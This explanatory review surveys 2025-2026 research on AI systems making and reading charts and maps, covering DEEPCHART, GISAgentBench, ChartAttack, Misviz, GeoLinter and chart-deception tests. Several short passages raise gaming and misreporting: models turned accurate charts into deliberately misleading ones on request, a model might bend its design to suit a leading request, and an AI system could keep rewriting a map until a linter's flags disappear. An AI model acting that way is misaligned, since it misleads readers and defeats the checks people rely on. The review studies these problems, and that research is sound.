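Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPCHART*, tested whether language models can make a correct chart from long documents. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, has 1,482 tasks based on scientific papers, US companies' annual filings, and market reports about start-ups. Each task has three stages, which the researchers call extract, reason and visualise. Some tasks ask for a company's cash-burn runway, the time until its money runs out. The model has to find the relevant figures in the filings, calculate the runway, and write a program that draws the chart. Experts had prepared the right answer for every stage, so the researchers could see at which stage a model made a mistake.

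They scored the first two stages with F1, a measure that combines the share of the model's numbers that were right (*P*) and the share of the required numbers that it found (*R*).

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a chart needs 20 values and the model supplies 10, of which 8 are right. Then *P* is 0.8, *R* is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.53. A low F1 score can therefore result from missing values as well as wrong ones.

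The score for the finished chart is the share of yes-or-no questions that it passed, such as whether the right group has the tallest bar. An AI model answered these questions and agreed with human judges on 94 per cent of 2,339 answers. The table gives averages over eight models.

| Documents supplied | Source values | Calculated values | Finished chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, experimental data only | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
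| Papers, full text | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Filings, relevant tables only | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Filings, tables and nearby text | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Filings, complete | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Market reports, as page images | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The researchers gave the papers and filings to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025, and to four models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B. For the market reports, they kept the first four and replaced the rest with models that accept images, including Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi-2.6.

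Some of the most convincing charts used poor data. On the market reports, 98 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's programs produced a chart, and its charts passed 74 per cent of the visual questions, but it scored only 0.20 for source values and 0.45 for calculated ones. Tang and colleagues call such errors "hidden hallucinations" because a chart drawn from a wrong number looks as tidy as one drawn from the right one.

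When working from the papers, the models found most of the source values but made mistakes in the calculations. Comparing only the models' inputs with the original document would have missed most of these errors, so a data check also has to repeat the calculations.

The scores probably make the models look worse than they were. A number counted as right only if it was within 0.01% of the expert's, so a model that rounded 12.34 to 12.3 would lose the point, although readers wouldn't notice the difference on a chart. A program that crashed scored zero. The researchers set reasoning to low for models that had such a setting. They also cut off any text beyond a model's input limit, which matters for the complete filings because each task contained about 700,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The two Gemini models still scored above 0.4 for source values on those filings, while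 the four downloadable models scored below 0.05.

The tasks are also harder than many real requests, because someone who gives a chatbot one clean table has already extracted the data. The low score for calculated values is the relevant result for that person, since a model that makes a map from a table still has to work out rates.

### The analysis behind a map

Many maps depend on calculations about location, such as which homes lie in a flood zone. Analysts do this work with a geographic information system (GIS), software for storing, analysing and displaying data about places. In *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave such work to AI agents, models that carry out a task step by step with software tools. The researchers based 349 tasks on questions that analysts had asked on an online forum, but changed the locations so that the agents couldn't find a published answer.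 One task is to calculate what percentage of the land within 400 metres of each New York census tract is parkland.

Every agent had the same 128 tools, and the reference solutions took about 12 steps on average. To solve a task fully, an agent had to produce a file that matched the reference file within a small tolerance. The researchers ran six models in July 2026 and published the results in August.

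| Model | Tasks fully solved | Closeness to the right output (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | 0.66 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 29.5% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3% | 0.38 |

The software rarely gave any sign that something was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed two-thirds of the tasks, but only 2.9 per cent of its tool calls returned an error. In 28 per cent of the failed runs the researchers analysed, the agent left out a necessary step, and in 18 per cent it took steps in the wrong order. Errors can also arise when map files use different coordinate systems. If an agent combines two such files without converting one of them, every distance and area it calculates afterwards is wrong, but the program still runs to the end.

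Output tables were also missing rows, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered only about 87 per cent of those that should have been there. On a map, a missing row can mean a missing town. A reader would be no better informed when an agent omits a town by mistake than when Monmonier's property developer leaves one out on purpose. In either case, a checker would need an independent list of what should be on the map.

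These results also have limits. Many failed runs came close to the correct result, judging by their closeness scores, and some of the errors might not visibly change a map. Each model had only one attempt at each task. The researchers didn't test Claude Fable 5, a newer model, because it had written the reference solutions, which three experts then reviewed. About 14 per cent of the failed runs were on tasks that all the models failed in the same way, which may mean those tasks were flawed.

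The benchmark by Pothuri and colleagues does not test how well AI systems design maps. They rejected forum questions about how to display a map, and they write that scoring purely cartographic products "remains open". GeoAgentBench, an earlier benchmark of 53 tasks that they list, uses an AI model to judge how maps look. But a map can look good even if its class breaks hide the counties with the worst figures.

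### Maps drawn as pictures

When AI draws a map as a picture, a checker may have no table or program to inspect and must compare the image with reliable maps. Kang, Zhang and Roth (2023) made the first large collection of such pictures for *The Ethics of AI-Generated Maps*, using OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 to produce 4,675 maps. The faults included place names in pseudo-words, a nonexistent region east of Michigan, and an outline of Wisconsin that changed from map to map. A request for a heat map, which normally shows where something is concentrated, produced glowing colours like lava. The researchers described the faults but didn't count them.

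Three years later, place names and borders were still weak points. In *Information Distortion and Cartographic Quality in AI-Generated Thematic Maps*, Sobczak and Gołębiowska rated 704 maps, 88 from each of eight tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Ideogram, Leonardo, Microsoft Designer, Midjourney and Wan. The maps covered four subjects, including population density and July temperatures, for areas ranging from the whole world to small administrative districts. They presented the results at a conference in September 2026.

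Titles, style and layout got some of the highest ratings. Thematic data (the temperatures or densities the map was supposed to show), place names and borders got the lowest. The prompts asked for a title, labels and borders, so the requests don't explain the difference. A professional look is therefore a poor guide to whether one of these maps is accurate.

The choice of tool affected the ratings most, followed by the size of the area. But the published summary gives no scores or version numbers, so it can't show how much image generators have improved since DALL·E 2. Sobczak and Gołębiowska didn't test the maps on readers, but they plan to study next which distortions make people trust a map less.

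Cartographers disagree about whether to publish such maps. In 2026 two members of the International Cartographic Association's Commission on Map Design set out to make a map a day with AI, and had made 182 by the middle of the year, according to the ICA Commission on Map Design's *Second Half of the Year Day (182/365)*. Some of the maps had obvious mistakes. The Map Room's *Gatekeepers, Luddites, Haters and AI-Generated Maps* mentions a map of the United States with two Ohios. It quotes the cartographer Daniel Huffman, who accepted that the two did not intend to mislead, but thought that sharing maps with known errors and no warning amounted to "professional negligence".

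The two cartographers replied in July, in posts collected on the ICA Commission on Map Design's *International Ranger Day (212/365)* page. They said they had left some errors in to record what AI does badly. They had not labelled the maps as made with AI because each map appeared in a post about the project and a label would make people more likely to dismiss the map.

The critics have the better case on labelling. People copy images out of posts without the warnings in the text, just as they copied the CDC's Barnstable County chart without the report that explained it.

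One of the cartographers also showed a way to reduce the errors by checking the data before styling the map. For a map of Amelia Earhart's last flight, he gave ChatGPT a list of her stops and had it plot the route. Once he was satisfied with the route, he asked for the style of a mid-1900s explorer's map and warned that he would check the positions again. The styling step can still introduce new errors.

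### Misleading charts made on request

AI can also draw correct numbers in a misleading way if asked. In *ChartAttack*, Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) had code-writing models turn accurate bar and line charts into misleading ones by changing the design but not the data table. The models chose from 11 misleaders on Lo and colleagues' list, including truncated axes, upside-down axes and three-dimensional bars. A careful reader could still work out the right answer.

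Most of these charts would pass a data check. The exception is one of the 11 misleaders, in which the lengths of the bars don't match the correct numbers printed on them. A program that compared only the printed numbers with the table would miss this, so a good data check also has to measure the bars.

The researchers then asked 19 AI models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions about both versions of each chart. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 17.2 percentage points on the misleading versions, with falls ranging from 4.4 to 26.6 points. On charts from two other collections, the average fall was 11.9 points.

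The model that made each misleading chart also specified the wrong answer the chart was meant to produce. The *deception rate* is how often a reader gave exactly that answer, since other wrong answers may just reflect confusion. When a model had answered correctly with the ordinary chart, it switched to the intended wrong answer 11.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent when it had already been wrong.

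In about 30 per cent of the new errors, the model gave the wrong answer that the misleading design was meant to produce. In the rest, it gave some other wrong answer. So the designs mostly made charts harder to read, and less often led a model to the intended false conclusion.

The models' scores fell by 41.5 points when too many bars were stacked on top of each other and by 30.6 with three-dimensional effects, but by only 1.4 with a second axis and not at all with poor colours. Rho and colleagues' students went from 81 to 16 per cent right when a line chart had two vertical axes. The charts and questions were different, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that whatever confuses an AI model will also confuse people.

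Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues also tested 48 people in a controlled study. Everyone first answered questions about 25 ordinary charts, and the two groups of 24 did about equally well. One group then saw 30 more ordinary charts and answered 88.3 per cent of the questions correctly. The other group saw misleading charts and answered 71.9 per cent correctly. The 16.4-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

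People still got most answers right with the misleading charts. They were advised to spend about a minute on each one and had a specific question to answer, which probably made them look harder than someone scrolling past. They also saw the charts without an article or a post around them. Thirty misleading charts are too few to rank the 11 misleaders, and the study didn't measure the general impression people formed.

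The choice of questions may have exaggerated the effect of misleading charts. When the researchers built their collection, they kept questions that earlier AI models had answered correctly with an ordinary chart and wrongly with a misleading one. Accuracy would probably fall less on ordinary questions about everyday charts.

The researchers also compared their system with one that picked misleaders at random. They ran this test on only one model, whose accuracy fell by 25.3 points with the AI's choices and 22.7 with the random ones, so the AI's skill in choosing added little. A misleader can therefore do harm without a clever or dishonest author, as when a program draws an axis upside down by mistake.

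The researchers gave the chart-making models a standing instruction not to distort charts, but in three trials it made no difference to how often they did. The trials were preliminary and used models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, so they don't show whether a commercial chatbot would refuse to distort a chart.

*ChartAttack* covers only bar and line charts. Its researchers say that only three of the 11 misleaders apply to maps. They also left out misleading titles and notes. The results therefore don't cover cropping, omitted places, class breaks or slanted titles, which are central to Monmonier's list.

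ChatGPT has drawn at least one slanted map on request. On 30 July 2026, one of the Commission's two cartographers asked it for an "official looking" world map of the United States' friendships, with every country almost black except the United States and its three supposed remaining friends, Argentina, Israel and Saudi Arabia. He published the request with the map and called the map his own perspective, modelled on wartime propaganda, but someone who saw only the picture might take it for a government map.

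### Misleading maps that nobody asked for

Someone who asks an AI system in one sentence for a map of cases by county may get a misleading map without knowing it, unlike someone who asks for a deceptive chart. This is the AI version of Monmonier's "bias by default".

Google Maps Mania's *Which states have the ugliest kids?* (2025) describes a likely example of a misleading map drawn from accurate data. The blogger typed "Show US states by population" into LalGeo Maps, a tool that makes maps from ordinary language. It produced a choropleth map shaded by each state's total population, with the US Census Bureau cited in the legend. The numbers may all be right, but the map breaks Monmonier's rule against shading areas by totals. The map did answer the request, and the numbers printed on the states help. The blogger didn't criticize the shading, and one map from one tool can't show how common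 the problem is.

The Takshashila Institution's *The Illusion of AI Mapping Intelligence* (2026) warns in general terms that code written by a language model can run successfully and still draw a misleading map. This warning is an informed opinion and is not based on a count of such cases.

No known study measures how often AI-written code draws a misleading map from correct data when nobody has asked for one. This is the largest gap in the evidence. Existing tests miss the problem because they either make the design choices for the AI or don't score them. Tang and colleagues told the models which type of chart to draw and how to lay it out. Pothuri and colleagues scored the data file rather than the design. Sobczak and Gołębiowska specified the type of map and an appropriate colour scale in their prompts. In *ChartAttack*, the models were told to produce bad designs.

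*DEEPCHART* does offer a hint that models have strong habits. In one experiment, the researchers gave eight models the data and let them choose how to draw the chart. The models chose the programming language Python in 1,591 of 1,600 trials, although GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had made better charts with HTML, the language of web pages. The choice of language doesn't itself mislead readers, but if models choose class breaks as consistently, one poor habit could appear in thousands of maps, and a fairly small test would be enough to find it.

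Such a test would be simple to design. Researchers could collect tables that are easy to map badly, such as case counts for counties of very different sizes, or rates with one extreme value, as in Monmonier's 28 towns. They would give each table to several models with a short, neutral request that includes no design advice, and repeat each request several times because the answers vary. A program could then record whether the model divided by population, which projection and class breaks it used, and how many areas changed shade when the program redrew the map with other standard breaks. Readers would need to see only a sample of the maps.

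The researchers would also need to compare the AI's maps with maps of the same tables made by human analysts, and with others made using the default settings of ordinary mapping software. If 30 per cent of the AI's maps shaded areas by totals, that would be worse than the analysts' record if they did so 5 per cent of the time, but better if they did so half the time.

Some requests would be hard to classify. The client in Narechania and colleagues' interviews who wanted three districts in bright red didn't ask for a lie, and may have believed that those districts were the problem. A chatbot user might ask for a map "that shows our programme is working". Researchers could give a model the same table with a neutral request and with a leading one, then compare the class breaks, dates and titles. If the model changed these to suit the user, a check that used only neutral requests would underestimate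 how often it misleads.

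## Tests of programs that look for design flaws

AI systems can draw maps faster than people can review them, so a program that finds design flaws would be useful even if it missed some. Developers have tried two approaches. A linter checks the instructions behind a graphic against written rules. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, examines the finished picture. In one large test, a linter given each chart's exact axes was almost always right about the few faults it covered. The best vision-language models found most of the misleading charts but also flagged many sound ones.

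### How a linter checks a map

*GeoLinter* turns advice from cartography textbooks and experiments into rules for choropleth maps. The program reads a map's specification, a short text that sets the data file, colours, projection and other design choices. Its first five rules check whether the specification can produce a choropleth map at all, for example whether it names a data file and a column to colour by. If the specification omits a setting, the program looks up the drawing software's default, so it also checks choices the mapmaker didn't know about.

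The program then checks the map against each of eight design rules separately. When the map breaks a rule, the program displays an explanation and a suggested fix. If the user accepts the fix, the program rewrites the specification and redraws the map.

| What the program flags | Entry on Monmonier's list |
|---|---|
| A total instead of a rate | Shading for totals |
| A projection that doesn't keep areas in proportion | Distorted areas |
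| Fewer than three classes or more than seven | Class breaks |
| Class breaks that group unlike values | Class breaks |
| A missing title, or a legend without units | Titles, but not slanted ones |
| Shades, borders or a background too alike to tell apart (three rules) | Colour, in part |

The rule about unlike values depends on a formula called the goodness of variance fit:

GVF = 100 × (1 − SSW/SST)

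SST is the sum of the squared differences between each value and the average of all the values. SSW is the same sum, but it uses the average of each value's own class. A score of 100 means that the values within each class are identical. GeoLinter calculates the score for many possible sets of breaks and flags a map that scores below the average of those scores, a threshold that the developers call arbitrary.

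For Monmonier's 28 towns, the formula gives the four equal intervals a score of 87 and the quartiles only 57, although the equal-interval map is pale almost everywhere. Equal intervals score well because they put the town with 8.9 televisions per household in a class of its own, and squaring the differences gives that town enormous weight. Monmonier's own five classes score 97, partly because extra classes usually raise the score. The formula measures how similar the values in each class are, not how well people read the map. In Brewer and Pickle's experiment, quantiles were among the best methods for readers.

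GeoLinter has no rule for several entries on Monmonier's list, including cropping, omitted places, mismatched dates and distracting detail. Its colour rules test whether people can tell the shades apart, but not whether the shades run from light to dark, so a rainbow scheme could pass, though the colours GeoLinter suggests avoid this problem. It also accepts any title the user writes, so "Job Losses" and "Labor Force Participation" would both pass.

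### What 30 students did with it

The developers tested an early version on 30 computer science students with no formal training in cartography. After a lesson and a quiz, the students used it to repair maps of population density in Montréal, education in Georgia and unemployment in the United States. They fixed 98, 95 and 100 per cent of the known flaws in the three maps.

This was an easy test, because GeoLinter pointed out each flaw and offered a fix. The study had no comparison group working without the program, and the developers didn't show the repaired maps to readers. They leave a review of the program's maps by a panel of experts to future work.

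Some students also introduced a problem by changing the projection. The Montréal and Georgia maps started in one that keeps areas in proportion, but 11 students switched the Montréal map to the Mercator, and eight switched the Georgia map. One said this matched how Georgia looks on Google Maps. Another said the distortion didn't matter for a single state, which is partly true. Georgia runs from about 30 to 35 degrees north, so by its area formula, the Mercator enlarges the state's northern edge only about a tenth more than its southern edge.

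The developers responded by allowing only projections that keep areas in proportion. As a result, the program now flags harmless Mercator maps of single cities, which it previously accepted because the projection distorts small areas very little. The developers also added the rules about totals and titles after the test, so the students' results don't show how well those rules work.

### Real charts with labelled faults

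*Is this chart lying to me?* presents a much larger test, Misviz. Its 2,604 real graphics came from a website that collects bad charts, two Reddit forums (one for ugly charts and one for beautiful ones), and Lo and colleagues' survey. About 69 per cent contain at least one of 12 misleaders, such as a truncated axis, a three-dimensional effect or bars that don't match their labels.

The researchers tested three kinds of checker on these graphics. They gave vision-language models the picture and a list of definitions. They trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort images into categories, on tens of thousands of computer-drawn charts. They also wrote a linter with rules for six of the misleaders. The linter needs the values along each axis, so another AI model first read them from the picture.

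The table shows five of the results. The false alarms are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Misleading charts flagged | Sound charts wrongly flagged | Misleaders named exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 90% | 31% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87% | 59% | 27% |
| Classifier with image and axes | 92% | 70% | 12% |
| Linter with axes read from the image | 20% | 27% | 7% |

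GPT-4.1 judged 84 per cent of the charts correctly, but a program that called every chart misleading would have judged 69 per cent correctly. The researchers examined 30 of GPT-4.1's mistakes. Fourteen came from misapplying a definition, such as reporting two vertical axes on charts that only had several lines, and ten came from misjudging the size of bars or slices. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

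The linter did badly because the model that read the axes was trained on computer-drawn charts and often failed on real ones. On a separate set of computer-drawn charts, where the linter received the true axis values, 99.7 per cent of its flags were correct. But it found only 52 per cent of the misleading charts, because it had no rules for the other six misleaders. The same team wrote the linter's rules and the program that added the faults to these charts, which made the task easier than it would be with other people's charts.

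A linter suits AI that draws maps by writing code, because the code records the axes, colours and class breaks. A vision-language model is better for checking a screenshot of a chart from social media.

### What the 12 misleaders leave out

The Misviz researchers started with the 74 kinds of fault in Lo and colleagues' survey and removed most of them. They dropped those with fewer than 15 examples in the survey and those that confuse readers without deceiving them, such as a missing title.

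They also left out misleaders that deceive readers only when paired with a particular claim. The graph of Uruguay's COVID-19 cases was misleading only because someone used it to blame the vaccine, so a person labelling the graph alone would have had no reason to mark it as misleading. The researchers consider this a separate kind of problem that needs different detection methods.

The researchers also left out faults that take specialist knowledge to spot. Their example is a chart that uses red for Democrats and blue for Republicans, the reverse of the American convention. The people labelling the charts might not know enough about US politics to notice.

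These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but even with just 12 misleaders, the labellers agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The exclusions also remove most of Monmonier's list. Of the eight entries considered earlier for automatic checking, only class breaks have a close match among the 12. An "inappropriate axis range" roughly matches cropping, but it wouldn't cover a school just outside the edge of a map. Shading for totals, distorted areas, unsuitable colours, mismatched dates, omitted places and distracting detail have no equivalent. A high score on Misviz is therefore evidence that a program can spot a bad axis, but it doesn't show whether the program can check a planning map.

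The 12 misleaders account for 62 per cent of the examples in Lo and colleagues' survey, but the survey does not include faults that nobody had noticed.

Lists of design flaws can also contradict each other. Misviz counts cutting a continuous variable into categories as misleading, because it exaggerates the difference between values on either side of a cut. Taken literally, this definition applies to almost every choropleth map with class breaks. GeoLinter has the opposite rule and flags maps without classes, though either design can be reasonable.

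### Flaws reported in corrected charts

A test needs sound charts as well as misleading ones, because a checker that flags every chart will catch all the misleading ones. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, made 285 sound charts by editing the code of misleading ones to remove the fault. They showed these and 2,855 misleading charts from Chen and colleagues' collection to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, for 9,420 trials in all. They defined 18 misleaders in the prompt and asked the model to name every one that applied, or to return an empty list if none did.

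The right answer for every corrected chart was no flaws, but Claude reported 250 flaws in total, GPT 418 and Gemini 625. Those totals average 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2 per chart. A model could report several flaws in one chart, so these figures don't show what share of the charts each model wrongly flagged.

The prompt may have caused some of the errors. To show the format, it included a sample answer that named "Small Size" and "Cherry Picking". The most common false report was "Small Size" for GPT and Gemini and "Cherry Picking" for Claude. "Small Size" means text or graphics too small to read comfortably, which is partly a matter of opinion, so a few of the reports may have been fair criticism of charts the researchers considered clean.

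Among the misleading charts, all three models did especially poorly on line charts with cherry-picked data, and on line, bar and area charts that combined data in a misleading way. This is unsurprising, because a picture seldom shows which data the designer left out or what the figures were before the designer combined them. A linter that checks the code would have the same difficulty unless it also had the complete table.

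Seto and colleagues excluded two more misleaders, "concealed uncertainty" and "missing data", because their charts didn't seem misleading without the accompanying questions. "Concealed uncertainty" might have covered Georgia's incomplete counts for the latest 14 days.

### With and without a hint

Captions on social media charts can contain the errors that Misviz left out. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on 2,336 of the COVID-19 posts that Lisnic and colleagues had collected. Half of the posts had a design fault, a reasoning error or both, and Blasilli and Angelini counted all of these as misleading.

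Without a hint, the models barely did better than chance, scoring between 0.04 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of them, GPT-5.4, flagged 86 per cent of the misleading posts but also about two-thirds of the others. Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, flagged nearly everything.

The test may make the models look worse than they are. Even the version without a hint included a warning that the chart "may contain distortions, manipulations, or design choices that misrepresent the data", which probably encouraged the models to report flaws. The labels are also open to dispute, since they came mainly from one person.

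In other versions of the test, the prompt said that the chart was misleading, and in some it also named the error. These versions used only misleading posts, so they can't show whether a hint improves detection. To test explanation, the models were asked to rate how much each of Hullman and Diakopoulos's five kinds of rhetoric contributed to the deception. In separate runs, they rated each of nine possible intentions, such as selective reporting or a lack of skill.

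A general hint made little difference to how well the models' ratings distinguished between kinds of error. Many models identified the choice of data as the problem whatever the actual error was, even when it was a truncated axis. Their ratings varied about twice as much between errors when the prompt named the error, but a checker that needs this information can't be used to find the error.

Eleven visualization experts rated 12 posts each for comparison. They too received the name of the error, and they rated only rhetoric and intentions, so their answers don't show whether experts would have spotted the misleading posts better than the models.

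Without a hint, the models also gave similar explanations for misleading and sound posts. The explanations tended to be alike when the charts shared a subject, such as one country's COVID-19 figures, rather than a type of error. A fluent explanation of what is wrong with a chart is therefore poor evidence that the chart has a flaw.

### Why most flags can be wrong

If few charts are misleading, even a fairly accurate checker can be wrong most of the times it flags a chart. Suppose 10 out of 100 charts are misleading, and a checker correctly classifies 80 per cent of the misleading charts and 80 per cent of the sound ones. It flags 8 of the 10 misleading charts, but it also flags 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of its 26 flags, or 31 per cent, are correct.

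The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of charts that mislead, *s* is the share of misleading charts that the checker flags, and *f* is the share of sound charts that it flags. In the example, this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

If 69 per cent of the charts were misleading, as in Misviz, about 90 per cent of the same checker's flags would be correct. A test collection with a high share of misleading charts therefore makes a checker seem more trustworthy than it would be in ordinary use. The next table applies the formula to results from these tests, again assuming that 10 charts in 100 are misleading.

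| Checker and where its error rates come from | Charts flagged | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary checker, 80% right | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| GPT-o3, Misviz | 37 | 9 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4, COVID-19 posts | 69 | 9 | 13% |
| Linter with true axes, computer-drawn charts | 5 | 5 | About 95% |

The linter was tested on the easiest charts, and error rates rarely carry over exactly from one collection to another. Still, the linter finds fewer misleading charts than the AI models do but raises so few false alarms that someone who reads its flags wastes almost no time.

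Whether 31 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after a chart is flagged. An editor who checked only the 26 flagged charts would find 8 of the 10 misleading ones and save the time of checking the other 74. But if the program automatically blocked every flagged chart, it would stop 18 sound charts to catch 8 misleading ones. People who see that many false warnings may also start to ignore them.

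Nobody knows the value of *p* for AI-made maps, so a developer can't honestly promise that most of a checker's warnings will be right.

### When a design check is worth running

Checking a design with a program is cheap. Seto and colleagues paid an average of roughly 1 to 8 cents per question across all their experiments, depending on the model, and a linter costs almost nothing to run. An experiment with readers, such as the one by Nadib and colleagues, costs far more.

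A linter's flags are also easy to verify. If a linter reports that a map shades counties by total population, the mapmaker can check the column. A linter also gives the same result every time it checks the same specification. Vision-language models are less consistent. In Blasilli and Angelini's test, the models did slightly better at detection when the prompt also asked about the author's intentions than when it also asked about rhetoric.

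The main objection to design checks is that they miss deception through selection and framing, so they would have missed most of the misleading posts in Lisnic and colleagues' survey. A developer could crop a school out of a map and still truthfully tell a planning board that the map had passed the check.

Design checks also flag harmless choices. A chart of a patient's temperature should not start at zero, because a dangerous fever would look like a nearly flat line. A linter can allow exceptions, but somebody has to think of them in advance. A person can reject a bad suggestion, but GeoLinter's developers found that the students tended to follow its suggestions blindly. Some departed from its advice and switched to the Mercator projection, which most cartographers would consider a worse choice.

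Linters are still useful despite these objections, as long as the mapmaker decides whether each flag marks a real problem. Dates out of order, totals used as rates and bars that don't match their numbers are common and clear enough errors to justify a check that takes a second. Rules that depend on a map's purpose need more care, particularly if an AI system runs the linter itself and keeps rewriting the map until no flags remain. If the system followed the goodness-of-fit score, it could move the class breaks every day, as Georgia's health page once did, without anyone seeing a warning.

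## Tests of AI models as readers of misleading charts

An AI model can answer a question about a chart for a few cents, far less than the cost of an experiment with human readers. If models misread graphics in the same ways as people, publishers could use them to check every map and chart for false impressions. Vision-language models do misread many misleading charts, but the evidence so far suggests that they often misread different ones from people, and hardly any of that evidence covers maps.

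A model can stand in for human readers only if it misreads the same graphics they do, and similar average scores don't show that it does. Suppose an editor has ten charts, five of which leave most readers with a false belief. A model that misread only the other five would score about the same as people on average, but if the editor trusted it, they would redraw five harmless charts and publish the misleading ones.

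Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, gave eight models 851 questions from six tests of chart reading, including one on misleading charts. They recorded the share of right answers to each question from people and from each model, then calculated how closely the people's and the model's shares correlated across questions. Since even two groups of people don't agree perfectly on which questions are hard, they also split the human answers in half and compared the halves to estimate the best agreement any model could reach.

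No model came near that limit. One small model, Pix2Struct, almost matched people's average on the misleading charts when it gave a usable answer, but its errors across the tests followed a different pattern from theirs. The strongest of the eight models was GPT-4V, which is now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still the right one for testing whether a model can stand in for human readers.

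### The same data drawn twice

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, tested ten models on 800 pairs of charts. The charts in each pair showed the same data, but one was distorted, for example by an upside-down axis. The models were not told that anything was wrong. They answered on a seven-point scale, for example from a strong decrease to a strong increase. Across more than 16,000 responses, answers changed significantly for all ten models when an axis was upside down, for nine when the chart was stretched or squashed, for seven when an axis was truncated, and for only three when the chart was a three-dimensional pie chart.

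The researchers counted any change of answer as a sign that the chart had misled the model, even if the new answer was closer to the truth. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, corrected this with the *Deception Score*:

Deception Score = average of (|*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*|) over all pairs

Here *G* is the number of the right option (1 to 7), *O* is the model's answer for the ordinary chart, and *M* is its answer for the misleading one. The score measures how much further the model's answer is from the right one when the chart is misleading. In this invented example, a model reads four pairs of charts.

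| Distortion | Right option | Ordinary chart | Misleading chart | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside-down axis | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Truncated axis | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Three-dimensional pie | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Two vertical axes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The contributions add up to 5, so the score is 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25. Under the 2025 rule, the pie chart would also have counted as a deception, even though the model's answer improved. A low score doesn't prove that a model reads charts well. A model that always chose option 4 would score 0, because no distortion could change its answer.

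The 2026 study used 800 pairs and ten models, including some newer ones. It collected 16,000 responses without a remedy and 16,000 with one. Without the remedy, scores ranged from 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.64 for Qwen3-VL 8B.

Neither study tested human readers, but Rho and colleagues tested students on similar distortions. The table shows the drop in the students' correct answers alongside the Deception Scores of three models.

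| Distortion | Students, fall in right answers | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line chart, upside-down axis | 80 points | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 |
| Line chart, two vertical axes | 65 points | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Pie chart, three-dimensional | 54 points | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Bar chart, truncated axis | 26 points | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Map, misleading colours | 13 points | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

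The units differ, so only the order of the rows is worth comparing. An upside-down axis misled the students, GPT-4o and Claude most. For the other distortions, GPT-4o's order is nearly the reverse of the students'. Map colours misled Gemini most and the students least.

This comparison is rough because the two teams used different charts and questions, and the students were told to hurry. On the maps, Rho and colleagues reversed the colour scale, while Mahbub and colleagues used rainbow colours, jumbled colours or shades too similar to tell apart. Still, a publisher who relied on any of these three models would get little warning about three-dimensional pie charts.

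A model's weaknesses can also change from one set of charts to another. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 2025 study, stretched charts, upside-down axes and truncated axes significantly changed its answers. In the 2026 study, none of those three did, and the only significant effect came from charts of an unsuitable type, such as a line chart of separate categories. If a new set of charts can change the results this much, one successful comparison with people wouldn't be enough to approve a model as a stand-in for them.

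As a remedy, the 2026 study had the model write a structured description of the chart, including its axes and values, before a second step answered the question. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.10 to 0.02 and GPT-4o's from 0.50 to 0.26, though two of the ten models got slightly worse. The method helps someone who wants a correct answer from a bad chart, but it doesn't suit a test of what a hurried reader would believe, because hurried readers don't list the axis values first.

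### When nobody mentions a flaw

Some designers already ask AI agents for early opinions on their charts. *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging* (Panda, 2026) describes a test in which an agent based on GPT-5.2 rated ten graphics with known flaws, without being told about the flaws. The agent used two established questionnaires, one on beauty and one on readability. It gave one graphic full marks for beauty, and another 6 or 7 out of 7 on every readability question. Panda concludes that such agents may give too little weight to misleading design unless someone asks them to check for it.

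The evidence for this is weak. The agent rated other graphics very low, and Panda didn't include versions that weren't misleading or human raters for comparison. Neither questionnaire had a question about whether the chart was truthful. People might also call a misleading chart attractive and easy to read, so the high ratings don't show that the agent had formed a false belief. Still, because a misleading chart can get high ratings, a publisher can't use such ratings as an impression check.

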